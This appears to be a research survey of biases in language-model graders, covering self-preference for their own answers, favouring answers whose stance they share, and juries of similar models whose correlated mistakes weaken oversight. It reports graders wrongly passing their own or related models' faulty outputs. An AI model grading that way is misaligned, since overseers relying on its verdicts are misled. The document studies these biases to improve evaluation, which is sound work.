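| GLM-4.5 Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 36.1% |

Mistral Small hardly ever identified its own answer, yet it picked its own wrong answer about as often as Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS picked theirs. The synonyms reduced its self-preference the most, although its recognition could hardly fall any further. Some property of the wording other than recognizability must have affected this grader's choices.

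A test on programming exercises supports the same conclusion. Another model rewrote the graders' faulty programs in a different style without changing their output on the tests. Llama 3.3 70B then chose GPT-4o's correct program over its own faulty one in 50% of cases, up from 39%. It identified its own program in only 7% of these pairs before the rewriting and 4% afterwards. The samples are small, and for Llama 3.1 70B the rewriting made no difference against three of the six competing models.

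Mahbub and Feng then had the grader paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the grader's own style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose, even though the grader should no longer have been able to tell the answers apart if style were the only clue.

Their explanation is that once the styles match, the answers differ mainly in opinion, and "shared belief" becomes the cause of self-preference. The grader picks the answer it agrees with and also claims to have written it.

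This explains why self-preference survived the paraphrase but not why it increased. In the memo example, the paraphrase would make the rival's memo against entry resemble the one the grader wrote against entry, so the gap should shrink from 2.1 points (8.0 versus 5.9) to 1.7 (8.0 versus 6.3). Agreement may have counted for more once the styles matched, perhaps because fewer other differences remained. Alternatively, the paraphrase may have weakened the rival's answer. A grader that judges an answer wrong may restate it less convincingly, and the human comparisons of quality covered only the synonyms, not the paraphrases.

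In the study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, self-preference fell when DeepSeek V3 rewrote both answers in one style. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. First, DeepSeek V3 was neither the grader nor the rival, and neither answer kept its original wording. Second, the tasks differed. Two helpful answers to an everyday request often agree on everything important, so once their styles match, the grader has little basis for preferring one. The reading answers always disagreed about which option was right, and changing their style could not remove that disagreement.

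### Swapping the reasons

Mahbub and Feng set style against belief by swapping the reasons given for each option. The grader saw its own original option supported by a reason its rival wrote, and the rival's option supported by a reason the grader wrote. In the memo example, this pairing favoured the rival by 1.1 points.

The three stronger graders were more likely to choose the rival's correct option when a reason they had written supported it. The two weaker graders were less likely to choose it in that case, and they held on to their own wrong option more firmly when the rival had written the reason for it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognise their own writing better and favour it even when it contradicts their original choice.

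The result for the stronger graders does not mean that style outweighed belief. In the memo example, swapping the authors reduces the lead of the grader's position from 2.1 points to 1.1, but that position still scores higher. Any own-text effect above zero would shift some verdicts in the same way.

The quality of the reasons could also explain why the strong and weak graders differed. A strong model probably writes better reasons than most of its rivals, so the correct option was better defended when the strong grader wrote for it. A weak model probably writes worse reasons than its rivals, so its wrong option was better defended. Graders that preferred the better reason would produce both results without recognising who wrote it.

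It is also not entirely clear what the graders saw, because Mahbub and Feng describe the swap in two ways. In one place they say they paired each option with the other model's reasoning, and in another they say the grader generated a reason for the rival's option. The second procedure properly separates who wrote an answer from the option it supports. If they only moved the existing reasons, each answer would have contained an argument for the option it did not choose, and a grader that picked the answer with its own reason might have been agreeing with the argument rather than favoring its own writing.

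### What a model answers when asked which text is its own

The paraphrase result casts doubt on recognition tests in general. A grader that relies on style should do worse at identifying its own answer when the rival's answer is in the grader's style. The graders did better, so they must have used the content.

A model that is asked which of two answers it wrote can answer the reading question again and claim the answer that matches. This inference is sensible because a model usually gives the same answer twice, but it does not require the model to recognize its own writing. It also produces a correlation between recognition and preference, because the model decides both which answer it wrote and which answer is better by checking which one it agrees with.

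A small calculation shows how strong this correlation can be. Suppose a grader still holds its original option on 70% of the questions and has switched to its rival's on the rest. When asked which answer it wrote, or which is correct, it names the answer it now agrees with, but slips at random one time in ten. It will claim its own answer 66% of the time and prefer it 66% of the time. The chance that it does both is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.57, and the correlation is:

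(0.57 − 0.66²) ÷ (0.66 × 0.34) = 0.60

Mahbub and Feng measured a correlation of 0.63. Their graders may also have recognised their own style, but the correlation is not evidence that they did, let alone that recognition caused the preference.

Agreement can't explain the link that Panickssery and colleagues found between models recognising their own news summaries and preferring them, because two summaries of the same article don't take opposing positions. Models seem to use whatever difference is available to decide which text is theirs. Davidson and colleagues found that models claim the answer they consider best as their own. In the larger test by St. Amand and colleagues, when models saw two texts at once, their rate of preferring their own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how well they recognised it, depending on the kind of task.

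Models seem to rely on length and documentation to recognize their own code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, gave five commercial models 257 short Python problems and asked them to pick their own solution from a pair. Across 14 combinations of grader and rival, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the grader's own solution was longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84% against DeepSeek-V3, which writes terse code, and 31% against GPT-5, which writes longer code than Haiku. In both cases, Haiku apparently picked the longer, better documented solution as its own.

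Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the comments, type annotations and local variable names from all the solutions. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok 4 Fast fell from 82% to 45%. A simple program trained to tell the two models apart still reached 94%, so the code contained traces of its author that GPT-5 was not using.

They also tested preference by having the two models that wrote each pair of solutions, and a third model, judge the same unsigned pair. Comparing their choices cancels any opinion about quality that all three share. Only Claude Haiku clearly favoured itself. It chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's on 75% of problems, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Haiku's on 63% and DeepSeek-V3 on 64%. Much of this came from a general preference for documented code. When Haiku judged other models' solutions and only one of the two had a documentation note, it picked that one 76% of the time.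 Its self-preference disappeared once the documentation was gone.

The best evidence on the other side is still the training experiment by St. Amand and colleagues, in which models trained to claim another model's answers also began to rank those answers higher. The experiment changed what the models claimed and then measured the effect on their grades, which a correlation in an untrained grader cannot show. To test recognition fairly in an untrained model, a researcher would have to show it two texts that take the same position, as Roytburg and colleagues did for preference when they matched the wrong answers.

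### Choices without prose

Another approach is to remove the model's own writing altogether. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a list of 200 story constraints, each a ready-made sentence describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The graders rated the resulting 300 sets of constraints, which reflect a model's taste but contain none of its wording.

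The sets differed by model. A simple classifier that compared each set with the most similar others identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Some models chose much more consistently than others. Two sets by GPT-5.5 shared on average 41% of their combined items, while two sets by Mistral Large 3 shared 7%, barely above the 5% expected from random picks.

The same ten models then graded every set, without labels showing which model had chosen it. They scored each set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how well its parts depended on each other, and whether it could lead to a story worth telling. Seven of the ten scored their own sets higher on average than the other models' sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6, 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own sets lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points.

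Almost every grader rated Kimi's sets highly, however, so much of Kimi's gap reflects quality. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that, in simplified form, treats each score as a sum:

score = grader's generosity + quality of the chooser's sets + bonus for own set + noise

With all ten graders, the bonus was 0.18 points. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 had given nearly every set one of two adjacent marks. Without them, the bonus was 0.003 points, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.06. These two graders gave their own sets almost the same raw scores as the others, so they probably raised the bonus by not giving their own weak sets lower marks. This supports the view that grader error inflates self-preference.

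The finding of "no bonus" describes the average grader. When Chae and colleagues included all ten graders and let the bonus vary between them, the average bonus was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the bonuses had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some graders may therefore favour their own choices and others disfavour them, much as Yang and colleagues found with written answers of equal quality.

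On average, graders did not favour their own selections, as they should have if they rewarded whatever they were already inclined to choose. This limits the stance view. However, a taste in story ingredients may work differently from a belief that a claim is true. Such beliefs strongly affected scores in the experiments by Zahraei and colleagues, including the one with an invented person. The test is also weak for models such as Mistral Large 3, whose choices were hardly consistent enough to count as a taste.

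The blind test provides little evidence for or against the recognition view. That view predicts no self-preference where a grader cannot recognise its own work, and a grader has little to recognise in sets of ready-made sentences. Chae and colleagues interpret their result this way. They also see it as evidence against the idea that graders favour familiar material, but they did not measure how familiar each grader found the sets.

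### The same work under two labels

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the graders who had chosen each set, and the label was often false. For each grader they made 40 pairs, each matching one of its own sets with a set by another model that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. Since each model had produced only 30 sets, some appeared in more than one pair. The grader then rated both sets in every pair under the label "your own selection" and under the label "another language model", three times each. The labels named no model, so a model's reputation could not affect the scores. The averages, on the scale from 1 to 7, were:

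| Who chose the set | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label added about 0.43 points, and the true source made no difference. The second finding follows from the design, because Chae and colleagues had matched the sets on each grader's own blind scores. Only the blind test provides evidence about whether the true source matters.

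On average, graders gave sets labelled as their own higher scores than in the blind condition, and gave sets labelled as another model's lower scores. Six graders did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for sets labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by more for sets labelled as another model's.

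Labels also affected full-length writing. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label may lead a grader to expect a certain kind of proposal, such as an inventive but impractical one, since a general preference for its own work would not lower any score.

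These results support one half of the recognition view, that a grader tends to score work higher when it believes it produced that work, even if the belief is false and the work contains none of its writing. The name swaps by Panickssery and colleagues and the identities assigned by Lehr and colleagues had already suggested this. Neither those experiments nor these results show that graders form such a belief on their own.

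Labels seem to matter less when the grader can check the answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed 40 model versions the same proposed answers under different labels and asked them to rate the answers' reliability. Models rated an answer 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own rather than another model's. That is about a quarter of the shift Chae and colleagues found on story constraints, which have no right answer.

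Satla and Nagaraj also asked the models to correct wrong answers. In one set of tests, 34 versions corrected every error under either label, so these tests could not reveal a difference between the labels. On harder public reasoning questions, 18 versions corrected wrong answers almost equally often under both labels, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a stronger effect of authorship on a similar task. A model answered a question, then had a chance to change its answer with the original either visible or hidden. It tended to keep its answer more often when the original was visible. This tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed the answer 33% of the time with the original visible and 31% with it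 hidden. Agreement with the answer alone would not explain the difference, because the researchers changed only the stated author. However, the model was deciding whether to keep an answer rather than scoring finished work, so the result does not show how much this tendency would add to a grade.

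## Whether the two effects have a common cause

A grader can score a text higher because it wrote the text or because it agrees with the text's stance, and a single preference might explain both effects. A language model assigns high probability to its own wording, because it writes by choosing probable words, and to its own opinions, because it tends to state them when asked. If a grader gives higher scores to whatever it assigns high probability, both effects would follow. The grader in the memo example would favour its own memo because both the phrasing and the recommendation are what it would have written.

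### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(word | the question and all earlier words))

The sum covers every word and uses natural logarithms. If the average log-probability is −1.5, the perplexity is e^1.5, or about 4.5. This is the same uncertainty as picking from four or five equally likely words each time. If the average is −2.0, the perplexity is about 7.4, and the text is less familiar to the model.

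Because perplexity averages over every word, it depends much more on wording than on position. Suppose a grader gives a 90% probability to a memo recommending entry and 10% to one recommending against it, and a single word in a 300-word memo shows which it is. The log-probability of that word differs by 2.2 between the two memos. Averaged over 300 words, this difference raises the perplexity only from 4.48 to 4.51. The other sentences add little, because arguments against entry are predictable once a memo has recommended against it. An unfamiliar style, by contrast, could easily raise the perplexity from 4.5 to 7.4.

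A grader that responded only to perplexity would therefore be sensitive to phrasing and barely affected by the conclusion of a long text. Yet in the essay test by Zahraei and colleagues, one grader took 3.4 points off well-written essays for their conclusions. The two effects could still have one cause, but only if graders respond to the probability they assign to a claim, however it is worded. That may be true, but perplexity does not measure that probability, and the explanation comes close to saying that graders reward agreement with their own stance.

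If the account is correct, a grader should overrate familiar text by any author, and should overrate its own text no more than a rival's equally familiar text. It also should not favor text that agrees with it over equally familiar text that disagrees. Researchers have tested the predictions about authorship, but nobody appears to have tested the one about agreement.

### Familiar text by any author

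The main evidence for the account comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their eight main graders date from 2023 and are now of historical interest. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference against these human votes:

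bias = P(grader picks its own answer | humans did) − P(grader picks the other answer | humans did)

GPT-4 had the largest bias, at 0.52. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Some of this gap may be ordinary error. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, so the answers in the other 278 were probably closer in quality, and even an unbiased grader would misjudge those pairs more often.

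To test familiarity, they grouped the pairs by the difference in the two answers' perplexity, which is lower for more familiar text, then compared how often the grader and the humans chose the same side. Of the six models for which they could compute perplexity, four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether the low-perplexity answer was the grader's own or another model's. For all six, the model's own answers had lower perplexity on average than those of other models. Several Llama models, which had written none of the answers, were also more affected by perplexity than people were.

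This supports the prediction that graders overrate familiar text by any author, but the evidence linking that tendency to self-preference is weaker. GPT-4, the grader with the largest bias, is missing from the test because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity for it. Two of the four models that overrated familiar text, Vicuna 7B and OASST Pythia 12B, should have favoured themselves, since their own text was also more familiar to them. But Vicuna 7B's self-preference bias was close to zero and OASST Pythia's was negative.

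Wataoka and colleagues also suggest a different explanation for GPT-4's self-preference, which is that strong models may choose between good answers by how well each follows the model's own policies. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 simply gave the list. People preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. That preference would reflect agreement about how to answer, which is closer to a stance than to familiar wording.

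### Self-preference among equally familiar texts

A more recent test uses graders that check one criterion at a time and reply yes or no. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at outputs that had failed a criterion and counted how often the grader wrongly passed them:

ratio = (share of its own failures the grader passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures it passes)

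A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For programming, the criteria were 5,685 hidden tests on 177 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, so running each program gave the correct verdict.

For each of nine open models, Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs it graded into four equal groups by perplexity. In the group with the lowest perplexity, which held the most familiar outputs, the ratio for programming was 1.48, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.61. They conclude that familiarity does not account for self-preference. The less familiar groups provided little further evidence because they rarely included a grader's own outputs.

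The results for other tasks fit the one-cause account better. On IFEval, a set of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, all nine graders had ratios above 1 before the sorting, although few of these were statistically clear. In the most familiar group, the combined ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on medical conversations. Closer matching might also have lowered the programming ratio of 1.48, because the group included a quarter of all outputs and the grader's own programs may still have been the most familiar ones in it.

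The same nine graders were also asked which outputs they had written. On programming, the ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for their own programs that they did not. Pombal and colleagues interpret this as support for the recognition view. But models tend to claim outputs they rate highly, so a grader that wrongly judges its own faulty program to be correct may both pass it and claim it.

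*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines the role of familiarity in a different bias, the preference for answers in English. The preferences of M-Prometheus 14B, an open grader, correlated only weakly (−0.3 to −0.4) with the difference in perplexity between two answers, which leaves at least 84% of the variation unexplained. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the grader was still more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. The study doesn't cover authorship or stance, but it shows that a bias can correlate with familiarity without being caused by it alone.

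Labels provide a clearer exception. In the story-constraint experiment by Chae and colleagues, all ten graders gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. The labels did not change the work, so its familiarity cannot explain the difference. Labels do not always increase self-preference, though. When Ansari and colleagues showed their medical graders which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places out of eight.

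### Models that make the same mistakes

If agreement has an effect of its own, a grader should also favour other models that share its opinions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this on factual questions. They first needed to measure how alike two models are. Counting how often the models agree is not enough, because two models that are right 90% of the time will agree on most questions however differently they work. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

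similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 60% of five-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on another 4%. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and a high score means they tend to make the same mistakes.

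The test used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard problems in 14 fields. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. Goel and colleagues calculated the accuracy and similarity scores from the multiple-choice answers. Nine graders then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Graders passed more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though the smaller Qwen was right less often on the multiple-choice version (41% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama).

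Accuracy could produce part of this correlation, because models that are often right resemble a good grader and also deserve higher marks. So Goel and colleagues removed whatever accuracy could predict from both the similarity scores and the marks, then correlated the remainders. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed significant for all nine graders. The control is imperfect because they measured accuracy on the multiple-choice answers, while the graders marked the free-text ones.

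Authorship can explain very little of this, because each grader marked 39 models and at most one of them was itself. The result doesn't require favouritism either, though Goel and colleagues compare it to human interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. A grader with no answer key has to judge each answer against the one it would give, so it will accept mistakes it would have made. This fits the definition of the stance agreement effect, even though the grader has simply got the question wrong. Familiar wording may also have contributed, because models with similar training often write alike, but nobody measured the perplexity of the answers to check.

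The programming data of Pombal and colleagues contain a similar case. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B wrongly passed its own failures at 6.0 times the rate for unrelated models' failures, and it passed those of GPT-5, a related OpenAI model, at 9.0 times that rate. Authorship cannot explain why it was more lenient towards GPT-5 than towards itself. The two models may misread problems in the same way, although GPT-5's rare mistakes are probably also harder to spot.

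### Own text that takes no position

The reverse test is to give a grader its own text where there is nothing to agree or disagree with. A 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues of what they call "AI–AI bias" provides suitable data. It used products, scientific abstracts and film plots, each described once by a person and once by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's. Both descriptions rested on the same facts, so the grader's opinions should have mattered little.

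Laurito and colleagues found that models preferred model-written descriptions much more than people did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed their 21,828 valid choices to find out whether models also preferred their own. He treated the share of choices that went to the model-written text as a sum:

share = average + appeal of the writer's text + chooser's liking for model text + own-model premium + noise

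The premium applies only when writer and chooser are the same model. It was 0.013 for products, −0.010 for abstracts and 0.054 for films. Across all three it was 0.019, or about two choices in a hundred, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. Żatuchin also calculated the premium for all 120 possible ways of assigning each writer a chooser as its "own" model, and 17 of these gave a premium at least as large.

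The models' shared preference was far larger than their preference for their own text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The order of the two descriptions also decided many choices, but about equally often whether or not the model had written one of them.

The data rule out a large premium. Żatuchin estimates that they had a 97% chance of revealing a premium of 0.05, but they cannot exclude one of 0.03 or less. He runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he notes that the question bears on its business. Anyone can recompute his figures from public data.

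The one-cause account explains fairly well why models share a preference for model-written prose, if they find each other's prose more predictable than human prose. It explains less well why they show no extra preference for their own prose, since the results of G. and Lindsey suggest that a model should find its own prose the most predictable. Perhaps the difference in familiarity between two models' texts is too small to affect many choices. Nobody has measured perplexity for these descriptions, so this explanation is a guess.

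The five choosers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may differ. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the 2026 models that favoured their own medical answers also favoured their own conversations in 200 simulated consultations. They ranked these 0.53 to 0.62 places higher on average than the other graders did. But a model's medical advice also expresses its clinical opinion. Self-preference was large where opinions could differ and close to zero elsewhere, as one would expect if agreement were the stronger cause. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks were so different.

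### Own text that restates a belief

Żatuchin found a larger premium in an older experiment. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave models a question with two passages of about 100 words, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one passage contained the right answer. They recorded which passage the model's answer followed:

reliance = (share following the written passage − share following the retrieved one) ÷ (sum of both shares)

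Even when the retrieved passage was the correct one, all four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) mostly followed the model-written one. Żatuchin calculated an own-model premium of 0.148 for these cases, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.296. This premium is a difference in reliance, which runs from −1 to 1, whereas the 0.019 above is based on a share, which runs from 0 to 1. Halved to match that scale, the premium is about 0.07, still nearly four times as large. Passages by a model from the same family had almost as big an advantage as the model's own.

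Żatuchin's explanation is that when a model writes a passage about a factual question, it restates what it believes. The model can then follow the passage because of its wording or because of its claim, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two reasons. Product descriptions do not have this problem.

However, Tan and colleagues had partly checked for belief. They asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B the questions without any passage and kept only those where this answer differed from the answers in both passages. The models still preferred written passages about as strongly as before. Their figures also allow a rough calculation of the own-model premium for these two models:

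| Questions | Premium, all cases | Premium, both passages contradict the model's unaided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| TriviaQA | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If agreement with a settled belief caused the premium, the premium should have fallen sharply in the last column, but it barely changed. This counts against Żatuchin's explanation, but not decisively. A model that answers one way when asked directly and another way when writing a passage has no firm belief on the question, and its passage may still reflect one of the answers it leans towards. Each combination of models also had its own set of questions, and only two models were tested.

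Tan and colleagues trace the general preference for written passages to more ordinary causes. Those passages resembled the question more closely and were complete, while the retrieved ones often broke off mid-thought. When the researchers cut the written passages short at the end of a sentence, Llama 2 13B's reliance on them fell from 0.61 to 0.26 on Natural Questions. The models were answering questions rather than grading, so this is at best indirect evidence about scores.

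### Steering a grader away from its own text

A common cause might also show up inside the model. If one internal signal produced all self-preference, changing that signal should remove the bias. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Each of Llama's choices counted as right if it matched the majority vote of three other models, and wrong if it didn't.

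The researchers then looked for a direction in Llama's activations that would turn biased choices into fair ones. One method took the average difference in activations between fair and biased choices, much as Ackerman and Panickssery had done to find a direction for recognition in an earlier Llama 3. The other method learned a direction by trial and correction. The table shows how many of Llama's choices changed when the researchers added each direction to its activations.

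| Direction | Authors' names | Own summary, wrongly chosen | Own summary, rightly chosen | Rival's summary, rightly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | Hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Average difference | Shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Learned | Hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Learned | Shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

Three of the four directions reversed 97% of the wrong choices, but all four also changed correct ones. Fine-tuning Llama on the panel's verdicts changed fewer correct choices (8% to 11%), but it reversed only 49% of the wrong ones. Barzdukas and colleagues infer that self-preference involves several directions, or a pattern that no single direction can capture.

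The average-difference direction reversed almost every choice of Llama's own summary, right or wrong, and left most choices of the rival's summary alone. A simple push towards the rival's summary would do the same and needs only one direction, so this damage alone does not establish the paper's inference. The learned direction better supports the inference because, with the names hidden, it changed about half of the correct choices of Llama's own summary and about half of those of the rival's, which a simple push would not do.

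Finding several directions would also not settle whether authorship and agreement have separate causes. The study divided choices into right and wrong, and a news summary gives a grader no position to agree with, so any second direction would relate to quality or some other feature of the summaries.

The panel's labels are also doubtful. When people checked 283 of its decisions, they agreed with 80% overall but with only 44% of those in which the panel had called Llama's choice biased. In most of these cases, people thought Llama had been right to choose its own summary. So the 97% is good evidence that steering can change a grader's choices, but much weaker evidence that it corrects them.

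### One cause or two

The best argument that self-preference and stance agreement have a common cause is that familiarity affects scores even when the grader wrote neither text. The experiment with the invented Dr Anvik also fits this explanation, because the training raised both belief and familiarity. Both effects may also originate in post-training, which appears to strengthen the effect of belief and to create the link between style and claims of authorship. But that would not mean they share a mechanism, because post-training teaches a model many unrelated habits.

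The argument for two causes rests on cases where familiarity does not account for differences in scores. On programming tasks, self-preference remained even among the texts most familiar to the grader. In Mahbub and Feng's reading test, it also remained after the grader had paraphrased the rival model's answer in its own style. Labels changed the scores given to identical work. The stance a long essay takes barely affects its perplexity, yet it can lower the essay's score by several points.

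The two effects probably have different causes. Familiar wording probably accounts for part of self-preference, while most of the stance agreement effect seems to come from the grader's own position on the issue. This conclusion rests on studies that used different models, tasks and measures. No experiment has measured both effects in the same grader, reduced one and checked whether the other changed.

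Existing experiments each contain part of what is needed to test for a common cause. St. Amand and colleagues did not measure stance agreement in their training experiment. The Dr Anvik experiment changed a grader's opinion but did not measure perplexity or the own-text effect.

Training a grader to change an opinion would not show whether the two effects have a common cause, even with those measurements, because both accounts predict no change in the own-text effect. Under the one-cause account, the training changes which claims the grader finds probable but not how much it favours probable text. To distinguish the accounts, a researcher has to weaken the grader's preference for probable text.

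One way to test for a common cause would be to write four memos on each of many questions, as in the earlier example, and measure both effects in one grader. The researcher would then train the grader to give equal scores to its own text and to stand-in answers of the same quality and position, and measure both effects again on new questions. The stance agreement effect should shrink along with the own-text effect if one preference for probable text causes both, and stay about the same if the causes are separate. The researcher could also train a second copy of the grader to give equal scores to equally good arguments for opposite sides, and see whether the own-text effect shrinks too. Since this training might just make a grader more careful, the researcher should also check an unrelated bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

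Having many graders would matter more in this experiment than having many verdicts from each. Żatuchin estimates that his own design would have an 85% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 with five models making 3,000 choices for each pairing of writer and chooser, and a 92% chance with ten models making 200 choices each.

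## How treating the two as one leads to the wrong remedy

If the own-text effect and the stance agreement effect have different causes, a remedy that removes one can leave the other in place. The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a grader that wrote none of the answers. Suppose the company with the strategy memos brings in a grader from another developer, and it also favours entering the market. Like the old grader, it gives 7.4 to another model's memo recommending entry and 5.9 to an equally good one against it.

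The old grader scored its own memo, which argued for entry, 2.1 points above the rival's. The new grader wrote neither memo, so the own-text effect is gone and an audit for self-preference will find none. But the new grader still scores the memo for entry 1.5 points higher, and the company now trusts the verdict more than it did before.

A new grader is quite likely to share the old one's opinions. Romasanta and colleagues found that models from several developers gave much the same business advice, and Goel and colleagues found that graders tend to accept the mistakes of models similar to themselves.

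A new grader with the opposite opinion would mislead the company in another way. It might score the memo for entry 5.9 and the memo against it 7.4, a gap of −1.5. The company could then attribute the whole 3.6-point change in the gap to the old grader's self-preference, although authorship accounted for only 0.6 points.

### Hidden names and altered wording

Hiding the authors' names removes the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. The text itself doesn't change, so any stylistic traces of the author remain. The recommendation also stays visible, so there is no reason to expect hiding names to reduce the stance agreement effect.

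In Mahbub and Feng's reading test, replacing words with synonyms reduced harmful self-preference, but the grader's agreement with the answer seemed to sustain it even after a full paraphrase.

Layout may matter more than vocabulary. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the graders chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one, by 40 to 76 percentage points, while GPT-4o did so by only 10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, and the same four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

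Putting all answers into one layout should therefore remove a large bias, including any advantage a grader gives its own answers because of how they look. But that bias is mostly a general preference for certain formatting, which benefits every model that writes that way. Changing the layout also doesn't change an answer's stance, so a grader could still favor a memo against entry because it agrees with the recommendation.

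### Panels of graders

Another common remedy is to average several graders. Suppose five graders all favour entry, and one of them wrote the memo for entry while the other four wrote neither memo. The average gap is:

(2.1 + 4 × 1.5) ÷ 5 = 1.62

The author's extra 0.6 points have shrunk to 0.12, but all 1.5 points from agreement remain. If the graders vote instead, the memo for entry wins 5–0. That would be strong evidence if the graders made their mistakes independently, and the company may take it that way.

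Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, give a formula for what a jury gains when its members' mistakes are correlated. Let *p* be the accuracy of a single vote and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two votes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The chance *q* that a vote is right varies from question to question, because some questions mislead every member:

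s = 1/ρ − 1

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s)

jury accuracy = P(more than half of the K votes are right)

The Beta distribution describes how *q* spreads between 0 and 1 around its average, *p*. When ρ is high, most values of *q* lie close to 0 or 1, so either nearly all the members are right or nearly all of them are wrong.

Take three votes with *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7. Then *s* is 0.43, and *q* follows Beta(0.30, 0.13). The chance that at least two of three votes are right is 3q² − 2q³. The average of q² is 0.6370 and the average of q³ is 0.6033, which gives:

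3 × 0.6370 − 2 × 0.6033 = 0.704

If the votes were independent, the result would be 3 × 0.49 − 2 × 0.343, or 0.784. The two extra votes would then add 8.4 percentage points, but they add only 0.4.

Yang, Hou and Yang tested the formula on juries made of repeated votes by one model. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, the median error in predicted accuracy was 7.8 points when votes were assumed to be independent and 0.8 points with the formula. The estimated correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. Their example is Qwen3 1.7B, whose accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd choice, because a grader that is right less than half the time should become less accurate as independent votes are added.

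Repeated votes by one model are an easy target, but juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied nine models from seven developers. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. Kohli converts the average error correlation φ into a number of independent votes:

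effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. Elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

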